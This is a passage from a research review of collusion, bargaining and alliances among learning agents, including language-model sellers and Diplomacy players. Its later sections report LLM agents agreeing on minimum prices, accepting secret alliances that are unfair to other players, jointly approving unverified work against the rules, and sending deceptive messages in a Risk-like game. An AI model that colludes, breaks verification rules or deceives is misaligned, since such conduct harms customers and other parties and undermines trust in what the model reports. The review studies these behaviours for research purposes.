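D is 0 if the agent ignores what the rival did and 1 if its two sets of responses have no price in common. Suppose an agent charges a high price 90% of the time after its rival charges a high price, and 20% of the time after its rival cuts its price. Then D is (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7, and at κ = 0.2 the agent loses 0.14 per period. Sivachandran and Paleja scale profits so that monopoly profit is 1 and competitive profit is 0.66. The penalty is therefore about two fifths of the maximum gain from collusion, which is 0.34.

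The penalty misses two agents that always charge the monopoly price, whatever the other does, because their D is 0. CURB therefore also gives each agent five synthetic examples every 100 periods. In each example, the agent cuts its price, its rival keeps its own price high, and no retaliation follows. The examples use the profit that the cut would have earned in that period, so the agent learns that undercutting is profitable.

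### How well CURB works

In the two-seller price game, the results over 20 runs per method were:

| Training method | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.81 | 1.82 | 0.882 |
| Platform promotes sellers by current price | 1.45 | 1.72 | 0.071 |
| Platform also considers past prices | 1.52 | 1.57 | 0.043 |
| CURB, κ = 0.2 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.003 |
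| CURB, κ = 0.5 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.002 |

In the platform methods, an online marketplace uses rules to decide which seller to show to customers. Sivachandran and Paleja used these rules only in training and then tested the agents in an ordinary market. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about a platform that keeps its rules in place.

CURB had little effect at κ = 0.05 and a partial effect at 0.1. With three sellers, κ = 0.2 was no longer enough, but 0.5 brought the index close to zero. CURB also eliminated collusion in a game where sellers choose quantities instead of prices, and greatly reduced it among agents that used small neural networks instead of tables.

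Both parts of the method were necessary. At κ = 0.2, the penalty alone only partly reduced collusion, and the synthetic experience alone left it almost unchanged. When the researchers repeated the forced price cut with agents trained with only the penalty, at κ = 0.5, the rival no longer responded.

These results fit a mixture of the two explanations for high prices. Removing threats was not enough, which suggests that they were not the only cause. The invented examples did not work alone either, as they should have if agents kept prices high only because they had not discovered that undercutting pays. But there were few of these examples, and real experience of retaliation could have overridden them, so the ablation does not settle the dispute.

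### What the proof covers

Sivachandran and Paleja prove that with a large enough κ, no equilibrium that Q-learning settles on can rely on punishment. The penalty strength must exceed

κ* = (highest possible profit − lowest possible profit) / (ε − 2a)

Here ε is the smallest value of D at which a threat could still work, and a is the largest error rate allowed in identifying defections. Since ε is at most 1, κ must exceed the whole range of possible profits. In this price game, that range is almost exactly the monopoly profit, or about 1 on the researchers' scale. They tested κ only up to 0.5, so the guarantee does not apply to their experiments, even though the method worked in them.

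The proof also covers only two sellers and omits the synthetic experience. It does not rule out both sellers continuing to charge a high price unconditionally, and it does not guarantee that learning will converge. It relies on Sivachandran and Paleja's assumption that Q-learners sustain collusion through punishments that form an equilibrium. Best-response calculations by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that this assumption is often false.

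### Naming the harmed party

Retaliation also sustains cooperation that people want, such as the harmless arrangement between the two drivers who take turns giving way at a junction. If both play tit-for-tat, each cooperates after cooperation and defects after defection, so D is 1 and each earns 3 − κ per round. Either driver could avoid the penalty and earn 3 by always giving way, but the other could then earn 5 by never giving way. Even a small κ therefore undermines cooperation between the drivers.

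Sivachandran and Paleja define cooperation as collusive only if it relies on punishment and leaves a third party worse off than the competitive outcome would. But the penalty does not include the third party's welfare, so the designer has to decide where to apply CURB and which actions count as defections. Sivachandran and Paleja see this as an advantage because a designer can target harmful coordination and leave the rest alone.

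A designer could instead add the customers' gain, with weight w, to each seller's reward. A move from competitive to monopoly prices raises the sellers' joint profit by 0.229 but leaves customers worse off by 0.388, so it is positive-sum for the sellers but not for sellers and customers together. With the added term, monopoly prices would give the sellers less reward than competitive prices once w exceeded about 0.3. A smaller joint price rise could still increase their reward until w reached about 0.45.

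Subtracting the rival's profit from each seller's reward, as OpenAI Five did with the other team's reward, would also remove the sellers' joint gain. But if the price range allowed it, the sellers would push the price down to 1.25, well below the competitive level. This would help customers in the short term but could drive sellers with fixed costs out of business.

Sellers have little reason to adopt any of these rewards, because each would reduce their profits. A regulator or marketplace would probably have to require them.

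### Language models as sellers

A language model can collude without training in the price game, because it already knows about prices, rivals and cartels. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), between three and eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale cost, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by using a public list of offers.

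The agreements on minimum prices are clear evidence of collusion. The price matching is harder to interpret, because competition can also lead sellers with equal costs to charge the same price, and Anthropic does not say how high the matched prices were. Anthropic also does not describe training the agents on the game's profits, so they appear to have acted on their instructions and existing knowledge.

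The wording of the agents' instructions can greatly affect prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with two prompts, neither of which told the agents to collude. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were much higher when the prompt emphasised long-term profit than when it pointed out that lower prices could increase sales.

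Some evidence also suggests that language models keep prices high without threats. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B in a two-seller game with the same kind of demand that Calvano and colleagues used. On a price scale from 0 at the competitive level to 1 at the monopoly level, the agents reached 0.96. When one agent cut its price to the most profitable level, its rival responded with a cut about half as large, whereas Q-learners responded with a cut 1.3 times as large as the original. None of the model's responses mentioned a price war or retaliation. With a short-sighted objective, the agents still reached 0.90, which would be surprising if fear of future punishment kept prices up. But multiplying all prices by ten reduced the figure to 0.25, so the behaviour may depend on superficial features of the game.

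If language models collude without retaliating, a CURB penalty would have little to penalise. The pursuit of long-term profit is also not enough to explain their high prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) points out that PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also maximises total reward over time but did not produce the same high prices. The language-model agents could also earn more than the standard learning algorithms they competed against, which might encourage sellers to adopt language models.

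### Accepting an unfair alliance

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* tested whether models would collude when they could refuse. It offered an agent a private channel or strategic hints to share with one partner, and stated that this was secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models accepted each offer at least 98% of the time.

Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. But when the offer described the same tools neutrally, their acceptance rates rose:

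| Model | Private channel | Strategic hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 49% |

Refusal therefore depended more on how the tool was described than on what it could do. The agents' objective also mattered for some models. Without an instruction to maximise points and survival, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, while all eight models with downloadable weights accepted them as often as they did with it.

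An alliance also needed a willing partner. GPT-4.1 accepted every unfair offer of hints, but only 3% of those offers led to an alliance because it usually chose Claude as its partner, and Claude refused. The researchers used four small models to test how alliances affected play, and alliance members pulled ahead of the other players. They prompted all the models in this study without any additional training.

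### Collusion that outlasts its reward

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether a designer can stop collusion by removing the reward that caused it, using pairs of language-model agents that checked each other's programming work. The rules allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only after seeing a complete record of it, but the record was too long to send. The scoring rewarded verdicts that matched the true quality of the work, so approving it usually earned points. A pair counted as colluding if both agents approved without the complete record.

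Cahyono saved each pair's history after its second joint approval and then continued from that point under different conditions. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents broke the rule:

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has ended | 56% | 100% | 97% |
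| Unexplained 10-point penalty for breaking the rule | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward ends and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward didn't collude, so the reward was needed to start collusion but not to maintain it. The models were only prompted, so their weights stayed the same, and they learned from the record of earlier rounds, which they could still read. This explains why erasing the record stopped the collusion when removing the reward did not.

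Replacing one agent had a different effect than it did with Q-learners. A Q-learner's policy depends on its old partner's prices, whereas these agents had learned a habit they could apply with any partner. If the reward had ended, the newcomer always followed the rule, but the remaining agent still approved unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, the new pair colluded again within five rounds in half the runs with GPT-6-Luna, 13 of 15 with Gemini and all 15 with DeepSeek.

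This collusion is milder than price fixing, because the task gave the agents no way to follow the rule and still approve good work. When Cahyono allowed complete records and planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding approved the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Sellers may be harder to correct, because they collude for profit. Cahyono also tried a price game with GPT-6-Luna but could not use it to test persistence, because even new agents did not price competitively.

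The experiments with Anthropic's agents, the secret alliances and the checking task don't show what would happen if a developer trained language models on the profits from a price game. Such training could strengthen collusion or destroy it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary selfish training made fairly cooperative language models greedy. If it had the same effect on sellers, they might undercut each other, which would be good for customers.

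## Negotiation and alliance games

Players in bargaining games earn little or nothing until they agree, whereas rival sellers can collude without communicating. Each player also wants the larger share of the deal. Alliance games add another difficulty, because two players who cooperate usually do so against a third. In both kinds of game, the outcome depends on what an agent is rewarded for and which agents it trains with, and some experiments can separate the two effects.

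### Teaching GPT-3.5 to bargain

Liao and colleagues used Deal or No Deal, the negotiation game mentioned earlier, in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player knows only its own values for the items, which add up to at most 10 points. The players exchange messages, then each privately submits a list of the items it claims. If the two lists don't add up to exactly the items available, both players score zero.

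The researchers trained GPT-3.5, then the most capable model that the public could fine-tune, with the reward weight λ set to −1, 0 or 1. For each value they ran up to ten rounds of a simple loop:

1. Two copies of the model play 500 games.
2. The program stores each game twice, once from each player's side, along with that player's reward.
3. It calculates the average reward and discards every record that did not beat it.
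4. It fine-tunes the model to imitate the remaining records.

At λ = 1, a player's reward is the sum of the two scores, so the two settings below have different scales. The highest possible average reward when copies play each other is 7.5 at λ = 0 and 15 at λ = 1.

| | λ = 0, before | λ = 0, after | λ = 1, before | λ = 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward with a copy | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 12.1 |
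| Reward with people | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Games with a copy that ended in a deal | 6.8% | 96.4% | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Games with people that ended in a deal | 13.3% | 76.5% | 32.7% | 64.0% |

GPT-4, a stronger model that the researchers did not train, averaged 4.3 and 8.8 with copies of itself.

Most of the improvement came from learning to finish the game. At λ = 0 the average score started at 0.4, so a deal that gave a player even one point passed the filter, and in the first round the model learned to reach deals of almost any kind. It also learned to follow the format and to stop inventing items. Liao and colleagues found that scores did not rise during training in the λ = 0 games with people that ended in a deal. Fine-tuning on 300 games between people raised the model's reward when playing with a copy of itself to 5.3 before any self-play, which also suggests that the model mainly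 had to learn how the game works.

At λ = −1 the training failed. A player who refuses a deal gets 0, and any deal that gives one player a positive reward gives the other an equally large negative one, so the player who would lose should refuse. Because so few games produced a positive reward, the researchers also kept records of deals that scored zero. The model then learned to submit the items that the *other* player should receive. Two copies that both do this still submit compatible lists, but the lists clash when the model plays anyone else. The model reached more deals with copies of itself but did not improve against GPT-4, and in preliminary games with people it failed to reach a deal about 95% of the time.

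The model trained with copies of itself at all three values of λ, but only λ = −1 failed, so the reward is probably the cause, although the filter differed too. But the swapped lists also depended on a partner with the same misunderstanding. A person or a different model in the training games would have exposed the mistake at once.

### What happens when claims conflict

The success at λ = 0 seems to contradict a later result by Piche and colleagues, in which newer language models trained with selfish rewards on similar division games became greedy. One likely reason is that the games treat conflicting claims differently. In Deal or No Deal, two players who both claim everything get nothing. In the later games, the program divides the items in proportion to the claims, so asking for more never reduces a player's share.

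Suppose there are ten coins, worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. If both claim all ten, they get five coins each, worth 50 and 5 points, for an average of 27.5, which is what the greedy agents earned in Trust-and-Split. If the player who values the coins more takes them all, the average is 50. A selfish player has no reason to give way in a single round, but the player who values the coins less would give way at any reward weight above 0.1, since it loses 5 points and its partner gains 50.

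Piche and colleagues also trained the model on the sum of both players' rewards (λ = 1), and it averaged 49.9 with copies of itself, compared with 27.5 for the greedy agents. Both kinds of agent trained in self-play, so the difference comes from the reward. The cooperative agents earned only 17.5 against a greedy player. They had trained only with other cooperators, so they had no reason to learn to defend themselves.

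Several projects use reinforcement learning to teach language models to bargain, but they choose different training partners. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains a buyer against another language model acting as the seller, and rewards the buyer for economic surplus and for respecting its constraints. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) uses self-play to train models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to trade five kinds of resources. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) studies how model size affects the results of training a seller.

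### Alliances when the total is fixed

With three players, the rewards can add up to zero while two of the players profit at the expense of the third.

OpenAI's subtraction would therefore not prevent cooperation in a match between three teams. Suppose each team's reward is its own points minus the average of the other two teams' points. If two teams leave each other alone, gather 6 points each, and together stop the third from gathering any, each ally gets 6 − 3 = 3 and the third team gets 0 − 6 = −6. The rewards sum to zero, as the designer intended, but the alliance still benefits both allies.

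In their work on alliances, Hughes and colleagues show that forming one can itself be a social dilemma. In a game they call Matching, three players each choose one of two actions. If all three choose the same action, they get a third of a point each. Otherwise the odd one out gets nothing and the other two get half a point each. If the third player always chooses A, the other two face these rewards:

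| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Players 1 and 2 do best by forming an alliance in which both choose B, which leaves the third player with nothing. But if player 2 chooses B with probability p, player 1 earns p/2 by choosing B and p/2 + (1 − p)/3 by choosing A, so A is better unless player 2 is certain to choose B. In simulations, two selfish learners ended up choosing A from every starting point except the alliance.

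This problem is common in small games. Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 symmetric three-player games with two actions and random payoffs, and 54% contained such a dilemma for some fixed policy of the third player.

In their chip game, three selfish learners threw all their chips away. The researchers also tried replacing one learner with a program that copied the first learner's moves, leaving the rewards unchanged. The first learner soon discovered that giving a chip brought one back, and the pair shared the win. A reciprocating partner was enough to make an alliance worth learning, but selfish learners did not learn to reciprocate on their own.

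The enforced agreements described earlier filled that gap. Each agent named a partner, an action it promised to take and an action it wanted in return, and an agreement took effect when two offers matched. When all three agents could make agreements, instead of only two, they competed for partners and their rewards kept shifting, because enforcement held partners to their promises but did not determine which agent would be left out.

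### Diplomacy from scratch

Diplomacy is a board game about alliances. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. All players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, so players usually need help to advance, but nothing forces anyone to keep a promise. In the "no-press" version, players can't exchange messages and have to signal through their moves.

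If nobody wins, a common scoring rule gives each player the square of its number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares, so the scores always add up to 1. Suppose six players hold five centres each and score 15.1% apiece, while the seventh holds four. If two of the six then take all five centres from a third and end with eight and seven, their scores rise to 31.4% and 24.0%. The player they attacked drops to zero, and the three uninvolved players with five centres fall to 12.3% each.

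In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a Diplomacy agent, DORA, using the game's score as the only reward and no data from human games. On each turn, one network suggested promising orders for every player and another estimated how good the resulting positions would be. The program calculated an approximate equilibrium among those orders, played it, and used the result to train both networks.

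In a two-player version, DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players. This version suits self-play because it is zero-sum and has no alliances. However, a program trained specifically to exploit DORA beat it in about nine games out of ten.

The seven-player game went very differently. The researchers put one agent among six copies of another, so that equally good agents would score 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program built on human games, and the human-start agent used the same kind of self-play as DORA but began from networks trained on human games:

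| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 3.2% or 7.5% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |

All these games used the same score, so a difference in reward cannot explain the results. The two DORA runs used the same method and differed only in their random starting points, yet each did badly among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues think each run settled on its own conventions. An order to support an attack works only if it names the exact move the ally makes. If two allies agree on a target but each expects the other to lead, the attack fails.

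### Keeping self-play close to human play

An agent that will play with people needs conventions that people share. Starting from human games helps, but further self-play can gradually replace the human conventions with new ones. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore added a penalty for departing from human play. Each player in training maximises

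expected score − μ × D(π, τ)

where π is the player's policy, τ is a model that imitates human players, μ is the strength of the penalty, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The best policy under this objective chooses each action a with a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/μ)

where Q(a) is the score the action is expected to bring.

Suppose people in some position make one move 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and the rarer move would score ten percentage points (0.1) higher. With μ = 1, the agent makes the rarer move 22% of the time. With μ = 0.1 it does so 40% of the time, and with μ = 0.01 almost always. The agent never makes a move that people would never make, however much it would raise the score, so it can correct human errors more easily than it can invent a new convention.

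The resulting agents, called Diplodocus, drew each player's μ at random during planning instead of using one fixed value, as if some players followed convention more closely than others. Each agent used a low μ to choose its own final move, so it could play more strongly while still modeling its partners as somewhat like humans.

The researchers tested several agents among a varied group of programs, and four of them in a tournament with 62 people. Each tournament game had one agent and six people, and each of the four agents played 50 games:

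| Agent | Partners during training | Score among programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Copies, from a random start | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Copies, from a human start | 15% | Not tested |
| BRBot | Imitators of human players | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-High | Copies kept close to human play | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Copies, some kept less close | 29% | 26% |

DNVI started from human play, but its moves became less and less like people's as training went on. BRBot is the most useful comparison for separating the effect of reward from that of partners, because it maximised the plain game score with no penalty on its own moves, while the other six players in its training games imitated people. It scored ten points more than DORA in the tournament, so much of the benefit seems to come from training with human-like partners. In Diplodocus, the penalty applies to every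 copy of the agent, so part of its effect also comes from changing an agent's partners rather than its objective.

The Diplodocus agents clearly outscored BRBot in games among programs, but their lead in games with people was not clear, because each average score had a standard error of about four points.

### Cicero and negotiation in words

In full Diplomacy, players also talk in private before every turn, and a self-play agent with no human data would have no reason to communicate in English. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) built Cicero, an agent that combines the penalty for departing from human play with a language model. They trained the language model on about 40,000 games in which people had exchanged almost 13 million messages.

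Cicero predicts what each player will do from the conversation and from what would benefit that player. It then chooses its own move and a desired move for its partner, and the language model writes a message that fits both. Other programs filter out messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or reveal too much.

This allows cautious cooperation. In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes to end a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, and pulls its own fleet back. If England responds with hostility, Cicero keeps its armies on the coast and attacks. If England offers peace but asks Cicero to abandon two important positions, Cicero pulls back its fleet but leaves its armies in place.

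Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people, with an average score of 25.8% compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. These games tested the whole system, so they don't show how much the penalty contributed. The no-press tournament is better evidence on that point.

Cicero was also largely honest. The score doesn't reward honesty, but the researchers built Cicero so that its messages had to match the move it planned at the time. It could still change its plan later, and it did not account for how breaking a promise would affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

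### A score that makes peace pay

Human conventions help an agent find allies, but they can't make all seven players better off, because the scores in standard Diplomacy always add up to the same total. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach et al., 2023) changes the scoring instead. Each winter, a player receives one point for every supply centre it controls beyond the number of units it has. The game ends after a fixed number of years with no outright winner, and each player tries to maximize its total points.

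A player with five centres earns 4 points a year if it has one unit and none if it has five. Together, the seven players would earn 34 points a year if they divided all 34 centres among themselves and disbanded every unit, but none if they each kept as many units as centres.

Disarming is risky, because a neighbour that keeps its army can take undefended centres. Mukobi and colleagues prove that peace can still be an equilibrium on a simplified map with at least six players. Each player takes one neutral centre, and all disband their units in an agreed year. If anyone breaks the agreement, the others rebuild and seize that player's centres. The earlier they disarm, the more everyone earns. The plan fails if they disarm exactly two years before the final year, because that leaves enough time to profit from an attack but not enough to retaliate.

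The researchers then had language models play both versions of the game against copies of themselves. The models took far fewer centres from each other under the new rules. Since the partners were copies in both versions, this is evidence about the effect of the new scoring. However, the instructions also explained the new aim, and the models were not trained on it. The experiment therefore shows how models respond to a different goal, but gives little evidence about what they would learn from the new reward.

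Mukobi and colleagues found that replacing one GPT-4 agent with an exploiter was enough to end the peace. The exploiter played like GPT-4 until the others had mostly disarmed, then switched to a policy trained by reinforcement learning on standard Diplomacy and captured centres. It disarmed again near the end to collect its points. It could profit at the expense of the six GPT-4 agents, which kept attributing peaceful motives to it long after it had attacked. The new score gave the agents a reason to disarm, but they did not retaliate, as the equilibrium requires them to do.

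### Recent models in alliance games

The models in that experiment are now three years old. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a language model for Diplomacy, while *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play the full game without special training. In early tests with this software, models ordered too many units to hold their positions. More aggressive instructions cut the share of hold orders from 58.9% to 40.8% for the small model Mistral-Small. Differences in how warlike two language models seem may therefore come from their prompts as much as from their training.

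O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, tested six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.2, in a conquest game based on Risk. Four players compete for 12 territories, and each has a secret pair of regions to capture. They can make private deals, which nothing enforces, and the first to capture both regions wins. The researchers changed what an agent could do or what its instructions said, and left the aim of the game alone:

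| Change to the agent | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| Cannot negotiate | 12.3% |
| Deals with only one opponent | 16.7% |
| Bargains more aggressively | 30.9% |
| Asks for more support | 30.9% |
| Deceives when necessary | 32.7% |

Losing the ability to negotiate almost halved an agent's chance of winning, even though only one player can win. The result for agents with a single partner suggests that the freedom to change allies also mattered.

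People also played the game, each against three models. They won 41.5% of their games, compared with 22.0% for the average model from the same starting positions and 44.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. People promised military support in about one in 16 of their deals, while the average model did so in more than a third. Judging by their written reasoning, the models also sent a deceptive message in about a fifth of their negotiations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in almost a third.

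O'Neill and colleagues changed only the prompts, but their results suggest that training on wins might encourage deception. An agent wins more often by deceiving more while its opponents remain as trusting as before. If all four agents learned to deceive, they could not all keep this advantage, because each game has at most one winner, so their average win rate cannot exceed 25%.
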